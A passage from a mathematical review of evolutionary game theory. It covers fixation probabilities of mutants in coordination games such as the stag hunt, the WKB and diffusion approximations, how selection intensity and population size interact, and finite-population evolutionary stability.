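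| Stag hunt with N = 100 | x\* | a + 2b − c − 2d | ρ_A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 | 25% | 1 | 1 in 4.9 million |
| a = 8, b = 0 | 12.5% | 5 | 1 in 7,100 |
| a = 4, b = 0.5 | 14.3% | 2 | 1 in 590 |

The third column determines how much very weak selection helps the mutant in a large population, and by that measure the larger reward is the better change. At β = 1, the half hare helps twelve times as much as the larger reward, even though it leaves the threshold slightly higher, because it halves the height of the triangle.

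Fudenberg and colleagues use the exponents to predict which of three languages a large population will speak when children rarely make mistakes in learning their parents' language. Two speakers of the same language earn 10 each if it is language 1, 9 if it is language 2 and 8 if it is language 3. Speakers of different languages earn 1 each. For each language, they add up the exponents along the easiest route by which a population speaking either of the others can adopt it, directly or through the third language. The population spends nearly all its time speaking the language with the smallest total. This is language 1, with a total of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for language 2 and 0.98 for language 3.

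In a second version of the game, speakers of language 3 earn 2.5 instead of 1 when they meet speakers of another language. This makes it easier for a lone speaker of language 3 to survive among the others, and the totals change to 0.70, 0.79 and 0.65. Language 3 now prevails, although everyone would earn more if all spoke language 1. Under the replicator equation, language 1 still wins from more initial mixtures than language 3, 35.2% against 34.9%.

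### The WKB method

The bounds of Fudenberg and colleagues do not determine the constant in front of the exponential. Mobilia and Assaf (2010), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, calculated it with the WKB (Wentzel–Kramers–Brillouin) method from quantum mechanics. The method is designed for quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude while their logarithm changes smoothly. The steps of the staircase, P_n = φ_{n+1} − φ_n, vary in this way. At β = 1 the largest step in the stag hunt is 392,000 times the size of the first, but each step is less than three times the size of the one before it.

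Each step is γ_n times the one before it, P_n = γ_n P_{n−1}. The method assumes that P has the form

$$P(x)=C\,e^{N R(x)+R_1(x)}$$

with smooth functions R and R₁. One inserts this into the recursion and collects terms of the same size. The largest terms give R′ = ln γ, so R(x) is the integral of ln γ from 0 to x, and R(x\*) = B. The terms smaller by a factor of N give R₁ = ½ ln γ. The constant C follows from the fact that all steps add up to 1. Nearly the whole sum comes from steps close to x\*, where P is a bell curve. For n initial mutants the result is

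$$\phi_n\approx\sqrt{\frac{|R''(x^*)|}{2\pi N}}\;\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\sqrt{\gamma(m/N)}\;e^{-N[B-R(m/N)]}.$$

For a single mutant only the term with m = 0 remains:

$$\rho_A\approx\sqrt{\frac{|R''(x^*)|\,\gamma(0)}{2\pi N}}\;e^{-NB}.$$

In the Fermi process |R″(x\*)| = β(a − b − c + d) and γ(0) = e^(β(d−b)).

Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, derived the same formula another way, by taking the exact solution of the recursion and replacing the sum of logarithms with an integral plus its leading correction. They also compared the formula with numerical solutions of the Moran process with a = 1.2, b = 0.1, c = 0.3, d = 1.1 and N = 100. The two curves are indistinguishable for every initial number of mutants, at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.7.

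For a process with two strategies in which one individual changes at a time, the exact formula already gives these numbers. But its products are awkward to analyse, and it does not extend to processes in which several individuals change at once or to games with more strategies. Assaf and Mobilia expect the WKB method to be useful in those cases.

Both papers leave out a correction of order 1/N. They let an individual count itself among its possible partners, which gives each stag hunter a slightly higher payoff than it would really earn. In the stag hunt with N = 100 and β = 1, the single-mutant formula gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. This agrees to within half a percent with an exact calculation that makes the same simplification, but it is 2.4 times the true value of 2.04 × 10⁻⁷. The extra payoff is only about 0.035 per state, but it accumulates over 25 states in the exponent. As N grows the factor stays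 near 2.4, so the simplification does not affect the exponential law. With the correction included, the formula for the stag hunt in a large population becomes

$$\rho_A\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{\pi N}}\;e^{-\beta(N+3)/8}.$$

| β (N = 100) | Corrected formula | Exact ρ_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70% | 1.12% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.74% |
| 0.5 | 9.03 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 2.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.04 × 10⁻⁷ |

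The formula is accurate when the selection intensity is well above 1/N, the condition Mobilia and Assaf state for their method. It therefore applies where the first-order expansion in the previous section is no longer accurate.

Assaf and Mobilia conclude that finite selection always opposes mutants replacing residents in a coordination game, however low the threshold. This holds once NB is large, because e^(−NB) eventually falls below 1/N as N increases, for any positive B. It does not hold in the population of 100 at β = 0.01, where NB is 0.125 and the stag mutant is more likely to fix than a neutral one. Chromosome rearrangements that reduce the fertility of individuals carrying a single copy face the same kind of barrier (see the section on real populations).

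### Where the diffusion approximation fails

Population geneticists often calculate fixation probabilities with a diffusion approximation. It treats the frequency of the mutant as a continuous quantity that drifts in the direction of selection and fluctuates randomly around that drift. In effect, it replaces ln γ in the exponent by

$$2\,\frac{T^--T^+}{T^-+T^+}=2\,\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma+1}.$$

The logarithm and its replacement are almost equal when γ is close to 1. At γ = 2.7, the value for a lone stag hunter at β = 1, the logarithm is 1 and the replacement is 0.92. Small errors like this in each state become large because N multiplies them in the exponent.

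Many authors further simplify the expression to a straight line through zero at x\*. Mobilia and Assaf tested this linearised version on the Moran process with a = 4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3, d = 3.8 and N = 100, a coordination game with a threshold of 49%. At w = 0.1, the exact values, the WKB formula and the linearised approximation agree well, though the linearised approximation is off by about 7% for very few initial mutants. At w = 0.75, the WKB formula still matches the exact values, but the linearised approximation greatly overestimates rare mutants' chance of fixation. Its exponent at N = 100 is 36.9 instead of 42.7, which alone overstates that chance more than 300-fold.

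The errors in the exponent grow like Nw² for the linearised version and like Nw³ for the full one. The linearised version therefore fails once w reaches about N^(−1/2), and the full version once w reaches about N^(−1/3). In a population of 10,000, these limits are roughly 0.01 and 0.05. Selection that looks weak in a single reproduction event can thus be too strong for the approximation.

In the Fermi process, the linearised diffusion approximation is more accurate than the full one, because ln γ is exactly linear in x and linearising cancels the approximation's error. In the stag hunt at β = 1, the full version gives an exponent of 0.120 per individual instead of 0.125, so it overstates the mutant's chance of fixation by a factor of 1.6 when N = 100 and about 130 when N = 1,000. Assaf and Mobilia call the linearised version's agreement a coincidence without general implications. This coincidence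 explains why earlier studies of the Fermi process found that the diffusion approximation worked so well.

Chalub and Souza recently proved similar limits on the accuracy of a closely related continuous formula, whose exponent contains the payoff difference itself. They consider Moran processes in which the intensity s decreases as the population grows, but more slowly than 1/N. If fitness is 1 plus s times payoff, the formula's error in the fixation probability is of order Ns², so it is reliable when s is well below N^(−1/2). If fitness is instead an exponential function of payoff, ln γ is exactly s times the payoff difference, as under the Fermi rule, and the error for coordination games shrinks to order s/N.

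These bounds limit the absolute error, so they guarantee the shape of the whole curve, from near 0 below the threshold to near 1 above it, but not the relative accuracy of very small probabilities. An absolute error of 0.001 matters little for a group of 26 stag hunters, whose chance of fixation is 52%, but it is thousands of times larger than a lone stag hunter's chance at β = 1.

### Infinitely strong selection

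As β goes to infinity under the Fermi rule, an individual always copies a partner who earns more and never one who earns less. The direction of change is then certain in every state where the payoffs differ. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, give the resulting fixation probabilities for a coordination game. Let i\* be the number of A players at which both strategies earn the same:

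$$i^*=\frac{N(d-b)+a-d}{a-b-c+d}.$$

Strategy A always dies out if the population starts with fewer than i\* A players and always takes over if it starts with more. If i\* is a whole number and the population starts exactly there, each outcome has probability ½. In the stag hunt with N = 100, i\* is 25.75, so stag hunting always dies out when there are 25 stag hunters at the start and always takes over when there are 26. This agrees with the replicator equation, in which the initial frequency alone determines the outcome.

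Under the Fermi rule, the time to fixation remains random even when selection is infinitely strong, because the two individuals who compare payoffs often play the same strategy, and then nothing changes. Altrock and Traulsen therefore propose a Moran process in which payoffs affect death as well as birth. In that case, infinitely strong selection means that the fittest type always reproduces and the least fit always dies, so every step changes the population. In a population of 100, a group of 25 stag hunters then disappears in exactly 25 steps, and a group of 26 takes over in exactly 74.

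The standard Moran process with fitness 1 − w + wπ has no such limit, because the selection intensity w cannot exceed 1, and even at w = 1 a less fit individual can reproduce as long as its fitness is positive.

Groups near the threshold behave deterministically only when β is very large. With 26 stag hunters in the population, each earns only 0.01 more than a hare hunter. At β = 100, such a group still dies out about a quarter of the time, while the chance that a lone stag hunter takes over is below 10⁻⁵⁵⁹.

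## Where the sign changes as selection strengthens

In the stag hunt with 100 players, a stag mutant fixes more often than a neutral one at β = 0.01 and far less often at β = 1. Its fixation probability ρ_A crosses the neutral value 1/N at β ≈ 0.0616. For the Fermi process, a short argument proves that there is no second crossing.

### Why there is exactly one crossing

Let L_k = −(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) be the payoff disadvantage that A players accumulate over the first k states. Under the Fermi rule, the product of the first k step ratios is exp(βL_k), so

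$$\frac{1}{\rho_A}=1+F(\beta),\qquad F(\beta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}e^{\beta L_k}.$$

At β = 0 every term equals 1, so F = N − 1. Compared with neutral drift, selection therefore favours A when F is less than N − 1 and opposes it when F is greater.

The L_k depend on the payoffs and the population size but not on β. Differentiating twice gives

$$F''(\beta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}L_k^2\,e^{\beta L_k}>0,$$

so F is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards everywhere. Such a graph can meet a horizontal line at most twice. F meets the line at height N − 1 when β = 0, which leaves room for at most one more meeting at a positive β.

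Whether that meeting happens depends on the slope of F at β = 0 and on its behaviour for large β. The slope F′(0) is the sum of all the L_k, and it is negative exactly when the mutant satisfies the finite-population condition behind the one-third law. For large β, F depends on L_1, a lone mutant's payoff loss relative to the residents. In a coordination game L_1 is positive unless the population is very small, and the term exp(βL_1) alone then exceeds N − 1 once β is large enough.

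- If F′(0) < 0, F first falls below N − 1 and then has to climb back, crossing the line once at some intensity β₀. Selection favours the mutant at every β between 0 and β₀ and opposes it at every β above β₀.
- If F′(0) ≥ 0, F rises from the start, so selection opposes the mutant at every positive β, as the section on weak selection already showed.

The exception is a population so small that a lone mutant earns at least as much as the residents. A's payoff advantage grows with the number of A players, so no L_k is positive. F therefore always falls as β increases, and stronger selection only helps the mutant.

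A mutant that selection favours at one intensity is therefore favoured at every weaker intensity too, but not at every stronger one. If a stag mutant in a simulation fixes more often than 1/N at β = 0.05, weak selection must favour it as well. If it fixes less often at β = 0.1, weak selection may favour or oppose it.

Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, proved more generally that in a game with two strategies and any number of players per encounter, ρ_A either rises steadily with selection intensity, falls steadily, or rises to a single maximum and then falls. Their proof uses a Moran process in which fitness is an exponential function of payoff. This process has the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi process. Nowak and colleagues had already found the rise and fall numerically in 2004. The theorem rules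 out a single minimum, which the review by Gokhale and Traulsen mentions as another possibility, because 1/ρ_A is convex and therefore cannot have a peak.

The number of players makes no difference because the proof does not depend on the shape of the payoff difference. L_k is a parabola in k in the stag hunt and can rise and fall several times in games with larger groups, but F is a sum of exponentials in β in both cases.

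### The stag hunt in numbers

In the stag hunt with N = 100, L_k = k(101 − 2k)/99, which is positive up to k = 50 and negative from k = 51. As β increases, the first 50 products therefore rise above their neutral value of 1 and the last 49 fall below it. The table shows how much each group changes the sum, with rounded entries.

| β | Added by the first 50 products | Removed by the last 49 products | 1/ρ_A | ρ_A |
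|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 15.2 | 89.3 | 1.12% |
| 0.024 | 11.8 | 26.5 | 85.3 | 1.17% |
| 0.05 | 28.5 | 35.4 | 93.0 | 1.07% |
| 0.0616 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 0.1 | 77.0 | 41.2 | 135.7 | 0.74% |
| 1 | 4.9 million | 48.1 | 4.9 million | 0.00002% |

The last 49 products can lower the sum by at most 49, while the first 50 can raise it without limit. At β = 0.0616, the last 49 have lowered it by three quarters of that maximum, and the first 50 have raised it by the same amount.

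The slope of F shows why the balance shifts:

$$F'(\beta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}L_k\,e^{\beta L_k}.$$

At β = 0 every L_k on the path from one stag hunter to a hundred has the same weight. The first 50 add up to +434 and the last 49 to −2,017, so the mutant benefits on balance. As β grows, the weight exp(βL_k) increases most where the accumulated disadvantage is largest and shrinks where the mutants are already ahead. At β ≈ 0.024 the two weighted sums cancel and ρ_A reaches its maximum.

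The reversal happens at a selection strength well below the level at which fixation becomes exponentially unlikely. At β = 0.0616 the largest product is only 2.2, and a hare hunter who compares payoffs with a lone stag hunter still copies the stag hunter 48.5% of the time.

Between β = 0.024 and β = 0.0616, the stag mutant fixes more often than a neutral one, but any further increase in β reduces its fixation probability. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) distinguishes two criteria, whether the fixation probability is above its neutral value and whether it is still rising with selection intensity. The two agree in the limit of weak selection, so studies of that limit do not need to distinguish them.

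The expansion for small β predicts the reversal if it includes the second-order term, which is −3.9β² in the stag hunt. It then peaks at β = 0.020 and returns to 1% at β = 0.041, a third too early.

Larger groups of mutants lose their advantage at stronger selection. Ten stag hunters take over with probability 11.3% at β = 0.1, above the neutral 10%, but only 6.9% at β = 0.2. Their probability falls to the neutral value near β = 0.13, twice the intensity for a single mutant. Weak selection favours a group of any size in this game, but every group of 25 or fewer dies out in the limit of infinitely strong selection that Altrock and Traulsen calculated, so each of these groups must lose its advantage at some intensity. The convexity proof covers only single mutants, so it does not rule out a larger group crossing its neutral value more than once.

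### One scale for large populations

The value 0.0616 applies to one game in a population of 100. To find the crossing for other games and population sizes, it helps to combine the quantities that matter into one. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, point out that adding the same amount to all four payoffs changes nothing under the Fermi rule, and that multiplying all payoffs by a factor is equivalent to multiplying β by it. In a large population only two numbers remain, the threshold x\* and the scaled strength

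$$\alpha=N\beta\,(a-b-c+d).$$

To see this, let y = k/N be the fraction of the population that plays A. The payoff difference at frequency x is (a − b − c + d)(x − x\*). Adding it up over the states from 0 to y gives

$$\beta L_k\approx\alpha\left(x^*y-\frac{y^2}{2}\right).$$

The sum over k is then N times an integral over y. If N grows while α stays fixed, which means that β shrinks in proportion to 1/N,

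$$N\rho_A\;\to\;\frac{1}{I},\qquad I(\alpha,x^*)=\int_0^1 e^{\alpha\,(x^*y-y^2/2)}\,dy.$$

Selection favours the mutant over a neutral one when the integral I is below 1. The exponent is proportional to α, so the integral is convex in α for the same reason that F is convex in β. It therefore crosses 1 at most once as selection strengthens.

For small α, one can replace the exponential by the first terms of its series:

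$$I\approx 1+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(x^*-\frac13\right)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(\frac{x^{*2}}{3}-\frac{x^*}{4}+\frac1{20}\right).$$

As α goes to zero, only the first correction matters, and it is negative when x\* is below 1/3, which is the one-third law. At x\* = 1/3 the second bracket is 1/270, which is positive, so a mutant with this threshold does worse than a neutral one at any α above zero. The mutant has an advantage only if x\* is below roughly 1/3 − α/270, which is 0.30 at α = 9.

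Further along, one has to evaluate the integral numerically. For four thresholds, the mutant's best chance and the end of its advantage are as follows:

| Threshold x\* | α at which ρ_A peaks | Peak of ρ_A compared with 1/N | α above which selection opposes the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.2 | 1.03 times | 9 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.19 times | 26 |
| 0.20 | 17.5 | 1.47 times | 59 |
| 0.10 | 71 | 2.9 times | 425 |

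The first and last columns also give the largest threshold a mutant can have at each scaled strength and still be favoured. At α = 26, for example, this limit is one quarter, compared with one third under weak selection.

The peaks are modest unless the threshold is low. In a large population, a stag mutant with a 25% threshold is at most 19% more likely to fix than a neutral mutant, whatever the selection intensity.

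In the stag hunt a − b − c + d = 4, so α = 400β when N = 100. The exact crossing at β = 0.0616 corresponds to α = 24.6, slightly below the large-population value of 26.3. The difference comes from corrections of order 1/N, such as the one for individuals not playing against themselves. With N = 1,000 the crossing is at β = 0.0065, or α = 26.1. The intensity at which the advantage ends is therefore almost inversely proportional to population size. For the same reason, at a fixed β = 0.01 the stag mutant has an advantage in populations of up to about 650 and none in larger ones. The same reversal occurs in the game of Taylor and colleagues in the first section, where increasing the population size, rather than the intensity, ended the advantage at N = 77.

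With a lower threshold, the reversal happens at considerably stronger selection. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, the threshold is 1/17. In a population of 100 under the Fermi rule, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors is most likely to take over near β = 0.095, with a probability of about 4.4%. It remains more likely to take over than a neutral mutant until β reaches about 0.72.

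### The critical frequency

Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, studied this boundary for a broad class of processes in which one individual changes at a time. The boundary consists of all parameter combinations for which a single mutant's fixation probability is exactly 1/N, and they call the threshold x\* on it the critical frequency. In a coordination game, selection always opposes invasion by a lone mutant in a large population, so the boundary separates populations in which the resident strategy is an ESS_N from those in which it is not.

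They measure the strength of selection by a variance, which equals 1/α here. Its square root is the standard deviation of the bell curve in the previous section, as a fraction of the population. They used a normal-distribution formula for the fixation probability with N = 10,000. The critical frequency approaches 1/3 when the variance is very large, but it is about 0.03 at a variance of 10⁻⁴ and about 0.0035 at 10⁻⁶. They consider 10⁻⁴ typical for a population of this size when selection isn't weak.

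A simple approximation reproduces both values. When α is large, nearly all of the integral I comes from frequencies close to x\*, and I is close to √(2π/α) · exp(αx\*²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives

$$x^*_{\text{crit}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\alpha/2\pi)}{\alpha}}.$$

The result is 0.027 for α = 10,000 and 0.0035 for α = 1,000,000. For α = 425 it is 0.0996, compared with the exact value of 0.10.

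The critical frequency never reaches zero, but it falls almost as fast as 1/√α. It changes little when measured in standard deviations of the bell curve. At the reversal, a mutant with x\* = 0.25 starts 1.3 standard deviations below the threshold, and one with x\* = 0.05 starts 2.4 below. Selection begins to oppose a mutant once the threshold is a few standard deviations away, because random changes then rarely carry its descendants that far.

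Chalub and Souza distinguish three regimes by how the scaled strength behaves as N grows. They call the dynamics quasi-neutral if it goes to zero, balanced if it approaches a finite nonzero value, and selection-driven if it grows without limit. The one-third law holds in the quasi-neutral regime. In the balanced regime the critical frequency is below one third but substantial, and it continues to shrink in the selection-driven regime.

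### Which rules the proof covers

The proof works for any rule under which ln γ_j, the logarithm of the odds of losing rather than gaining an A player, is proportional to the selection intensity. These rules include the Fermi process, the Moran process with exponential fitness, and Altrock and Traulsen's process in which payoffs affect both birth and death. In that last process the logarithm is −2βΔ_j, so the same fixation probabilities occur at half the selection intensity, and the stag mutant loses its advantage at β ≈ 0.031.

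McAvoy and colleagues give a reason to use exponential fitness beyond convenience. They require that an individual's reproductive output F(u) is non-negative, continuous and never decreases as payoff u rises, and that selection intensity multiplies payoffs. They also require that adding the same amount K to every competitor's payoff doesn't change anyone's chance of reproducing. This last condition implies that F(u + K)/F(K) = F(u)/F(0) for all u and K, and only exponential functions satisfy this and the other conditions.

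Under these conditions, the sign changes at most once in a well-mixed Moran process. The condition on K is the most open to doubt. If payoffs are food, one extra unit may matter much more to a starving animal than to a well-fed one, in which case the baseline affects selection.

For other update rules, the terms of the sum are not exponential in the selection intensity, so the sum need not be convex. If weak selection favours the mutant and the odds against a lone mutant grow without limit as selection strengthens, ρ_A must still cross 1/N at least once, because it changes continuously. But it could cross back and forth before settling below 1/N, so one has to check the number of crossings for each rule. The section on update rules covers the most common case, the Moran process with linear fitness.

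The rules agree more closely when selection is moderate. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu and colleagues show that all imitation rules with a smooth, non-zero response to payoff differences give the same fixation probability up to second order in β, after rescaling β. They therefore share the downward bend that precedes the reversal. For Moran processes, the second-order term also depends on the curvature of the fitness function and matches the Fermi result only in special cases such as exponential fitness.

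In a large population with α fixed, these differences disappear. Rules with the same first-order response differ in ln γ_j by terms of order β² or smaller. Over N states these terms add up to at most about Nβ², which is of order 1/N when β is of order 1/N. All of these rules therefore have the same critical-frequency curve, even where nobody has proved a single crossing for each finite population.

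Population structure can break the pattern. McAvoy and colleagues examined a star, in which one central individual is connected to all the others, and they are connected only to it. Individuals either bear a cost to benefit their neighbours or do nothing, which is not a coordination game. Under a rule in which individuals everywhere compete to reproduce, weak selection opposes a mutant that provides the benefit, intermediate selection favours it, and strong selection opposes it again. With 2,000 individuals, the mutant's fixation probability has two maxima as selection strengthens, the higher of them nearly 140 times the neutral value. The convexity proof does not apply because the state of a star depends on whether the centre is a mutant as well as on how many mutants there are.

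## Large populations and the order of limits

The stag mutant also loses its advantage if the selection intensity stays fixed and the population grows, because, as the previous section showed, the outcome depends mainly on the product Nβ. In the stag hunt at β = 0.01:

| Population size N | Nβ | ρ_A compared with 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 1 | 1.12 times |
| 250 | 2.5 | 1.18 times |
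| 650 | 6.5 | 1.00 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.76 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.00003 times |

Individuals respond to payoff differences in the same way in all of these populations. But there are 25 states below the threshold when N = 100 and 2,500 when N = 10,000, so the same small bias acts many more times.

A lower threshold only raises the population size at which the reversal occurs. For example, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a threshold of 1/17, and at β = 0.01 it loses its advantage once the population exceeds about 9,400.

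### Two ways to combine the limits

Many results in this field hold "for weak selection and large populations". The phrase is ambiguous, because it leaves open whether N times the intensity is small or large. Sample and Allen therefore take the two limits one after the other, in both orders. In the wN limit, the intensity goes to zero first and the population grows afterwards. In the Nw limit, the population grows first. Jeong and colleagues had introduced these names in 2014, and Sample and Allen added formal definitions:

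- A statement holds in the wN limit if there is a population size N\* such that, for every N from N\* upwards, one can find an intensity w\* below which the statement is true. The choice of w\* may depend on N.
- A statement holds in the Nw limit if there is an intensity w\* such that, for every positive w below w\*, one can find a population size N\* from which on the statement is true. The choice of N\* may depend on w.

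In a large population, a stag mutant fixes more often than a neutral one if Nβ is below about 6.6. This holds in the wN limit, because β can be made small enough for any given N. For N = 1,000 any β below 0.0065 works, and for a million individuals any β below 0.0000066. In the Nw limit the stag mutant fixes less often than a neutral one, because N grows while β is fixed. At β = 0.001 the mutant has no advantage in any population above roughly 6,600, and at β = 0.00001 it has none above roughly 660,000. Both limits end at zero selection intensity and infinite population size, but they approach from different sides of the curve Nβ = 6.6.

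The expansion of ρ_A for small β also shows the problem. For the stag hunt in a large population, its first three terms are

$$\rho_A\approx\frac1N+\frac{\beta}{6}-0.039\,N\beta^2.$$

The last term becomes negligible as β shrinks with N fixed, but if β is fixed and N grows, the term overtakes β/6 once Nβ exceeds about 4.3. Dropping it therefore assumes that N is not too large for the given β.

### What each limit predicts

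Sample and Allen use the Moran process with fitness 1 + w times payoff. This differs from the form 1 − w + wπ only by a rescaling of w. Leaving out ties between payoffs, their results are:

| | wN limit | Nw limit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_A | 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d) | (b − d)w if b > d and a + b > c + d, otherwise 0 |
| ρ_A in the stag hunt | 1/N + w/6 | 0 |
| A is favoured over neutral if | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b > c + d |

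In the Nw limit, the number of states in which the mutant is rare grows without bound before selection becomes weak. A rare mutant meets almost only B players, so it can escape extinction only if b exceeds d, and its chance of escaping is then (b − d)w. The payoffs a and c only determine whether a mutant that has escaped can take over the population.

In a coordination game, b is less than d, so selection never favours the mutant over a neutral one in the Nw limit, however large a is. The one-third law holds in the wN limit, and Sample and Allen found no counterpart to it in the Nw limit.

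Their proof that ρ_A falls below 1/N in this case has a gap, although the result is correct. The proof uses only the first ln N states, which guarantee only that 1/ρ_A grows like N^(ln r), where r is the ratio of the residents' fitness to that of a rare mutant (see the section on finite selection). The exponent ln r exceeds 1 only if r is greater than e, about 2.7, but r is close to 1 under weak selection. Using a fixed fraction of the states below the threshold instead closes the gap, because their products grow exponentially with N.

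The two limits do not always disagree about whether selection favours a mutant. Sample and Allen's introductory example is a mutant with constant fitness 1 + s among residents with fitness 1. Its fixation probability is

$$\rho_A=\frac{1-(1+s)^{-1}}{1-(1+s)^{-N}}.$$

For s > 0, the wN limit gives 1/N + s/2 and the Nw limit gives s. With s = 0.001:

| N | Neutral | wN formula | Nw formula | Exact |
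|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.05% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each formula is accurate in only one of the two populations. But the exact ρ_A is above 1/N for every s > 0 and N ≥ 2, so the order of the limits cannot change whether selection favours the mutant. Selection pushes a mutant with constant fitness in the same direction in every state, so all the products in the formula for 1/ρ_A are below 1, and ρ_A is above 1/N whatever their relative sizes. In a coordination game some products are above 1 and others below, and Nβ determines which of them dominate.

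### The regimes between the extremes

One can also let the intensity shrink as the population grows. Sample and Allen note that there are infinitely many ways to do this and suppose that the results lie between their two extremes. The three regimes of Chalub and Souza from the previous section classify these possibilities. If the intensity is proportional to N^(−p), the dynamics are quasi-neutral for p > 1, balanced for p = 1 and selection-driven for p < 1.

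The table shows how ρ_A compares with 1/N in the stag hunt for four such choices:

| Intensity β | Regime | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N² | quasi-neutral | 1.002 times | 1.00002 times |
| 1/N | balanced | 1.12 times | 1.13 times |
| 1/√N | selection-driven | 0.74 times | 0.00003 times |
| 1 | selection-driven | 0.00002 times | about 10⁻⁵⁴¹ times |

With β = 1/√N, the intensity goes to zero as N grows, so selection is weak in the usual sense, but the mutant's chances still fall sharply. Chalub and Souza write that the literature often confuses weak selection with quasi-neutrality. Quasi-neutrality implies weak selection, but not the other way round. They add that Nowak and colleagues need the quasi-neutral regime to derive the one-third law, and that most population geneticists mean quasi-neutrality when they write "weak selection".

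The regimes differ in how strong selection is relative to chance. A generation is N update steps. Under the Fermi rule with small β, selection changes the frequency x of strategy A by about βx(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)/2 per generation, and chance changes it by a random amount with variance x(1 − x)/N. Over 1/β generations, the changes from selection add up to an amount that does not depend on β, while the total random change has a standard deviation of order 1/√(Nβ).

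If Nβ grows without limit, random drift disappears and the replicator equation describes the population. If Nβ approaches a positive constant, selection and random drift both persist, and a diffusion equation with a selection term describes the population. If Nβ goes to zero, only random drift remains. Chalub and Souza therefore assume an exponent p between 0 and 1 when they compare the Moran process with the replicator equation. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) treats any number of strategies and also concludes that one has to take the limits simultaneously, in a precise relation to each other.

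The replicator equation and the one-third law both describe large populations under weak selection, but they hold in opposite regimes. A stag mutant can therefore be certain to die out under the replicator equation yet have a better than neutral chance of fixation under the one-third law.

Near a tie, a small Nβ does not guarantee that the weak-selection approximation is accurate. In the stag hunt with a = 3, where the threshold is exactly 1/3, the first-order term in Nρ_A is −β/2 and the second-order term is about −N²β²/60. The two are equal at β = 30/N². For N = 100, this is β = 0.003, so Nβ is only 0.3. Chalub and Souza give the general condition that N²β, rather than Nβ, has to be small if corrections of order 1/N matter.

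Stating the condition in terms of N times the intensity of selection avoids the ambiguity. Lessard (2024) does this in *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* for a population divided into groups, where an extension of the one-third law holds when the "population-scaled intensity of selection" is small.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

The classical test of stability depends only on payoffs, not on population size or the intensity of selection. Strategy B is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. Both strategies in a coordination game pass this test.

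The finite-population version, ESS_N, also requires that selection oppose the mutant's fixation, so it depends on both quantities. In the stag hunt at β = 0.01, hare hunting resists invasion at every population size. But selection opposes the fixation of a stag mutant only in populations of up to five or above about 650, so hare hunting is an ESS_N only at those sizes.

According to Gokhale and Traulsen, the classical condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in small populations, and necessary but not sufficient in large ones.

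Strategy B can resist replacement without being a classical ESS. In a population of two, where only b and c matter, this happens when b = 2, c = 3 and d = 1.

In large populations, a mutant with x\* below 1/3 can replace a classical ESS more often than a neutral mutant would, but only in the wN limit. Sample and Allen show that in the Nw limit, A can be favoured over a neutral mutant only if B is neither an ESS nor risk dominant, so the classical condition is sufficient.

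Taylor and colleagues identify three generic scenarios for two strategies in an infinite population and eight in a finite one, and the scenario for a given payoff matrix can change with population size. In three of the eight, neither strategy can invade the other, and selection favours the fixation of A, of B, or of neither. In a coordination game with fixed selection intensity, selection favours the fixation of neither strategy once N is large enough.

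Stronger selection has the same effect at fixed N if a lone mutant of either type earns less than the residents. The first product in the formula for 1/ρ_A then grows without limit. Pires and Broom note that earlier work had shown that outcomes under strong selection agree with the classical ones, first for the Moran process and then for general ways of turning payoffs into fitness. According to *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, simulations had not yet shown a classical ESS being replaced, because selection in them is usually strong.

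How large a population must be before selection opposes the mutant's fixation depends on the game. Suppose that a stag hunter without a partner earns b = 0.99 instead of 0, almost as much as a hare hunter. The lone mutant still earns less than the residents, and the game remains a coordination game, with a threshold of 0.33%. At β = 1 in a population of 10,000, the mutant is about 80 times as likely to fix as a neutral one. Selection opposes its fixation only when the population exceeds about 360,000. This population size grows without limit as b approaches 1.

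Molina and Earn (2021), whose snowdrift games the first section mentioned, prove that, however large a finite population is, selection can work against a mutant while it is rare and still make it more likely to fix than a neutral mutant, even if the mutation changes the trait only very slightly. A modeller who checks only whether a rare mutant does worse than the residents therefore cannot assume, without looking at the payoffs, that the population is large enough for that check to be reliable.

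### How the fixation probability itself changes with N

The benchmark used so far, 1/N, falls as the population grows. With constant fitness, ρ_A always falls too, but Pires and Broom found that it does not always fall in games. They studied the Moran process with positive payoffs and sorted games by the order of a, b, c and d, which gives 24 cases. They proved that ρ_A always decreases with N in nine cases and found only decreases in three others that they tested numerically. In the remaining twelve, it can increase over some range of N.

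Among the six orderings that are coordination games, only one allows an increase, a > c > d > b. This is a stag hunt in which a hare hunter earns more when its partner hunts stag. In their example a = 13, b = 0.5, c = 3 and d = 1, with fitness equal to payoff:

| N | ρ_A | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 1% |
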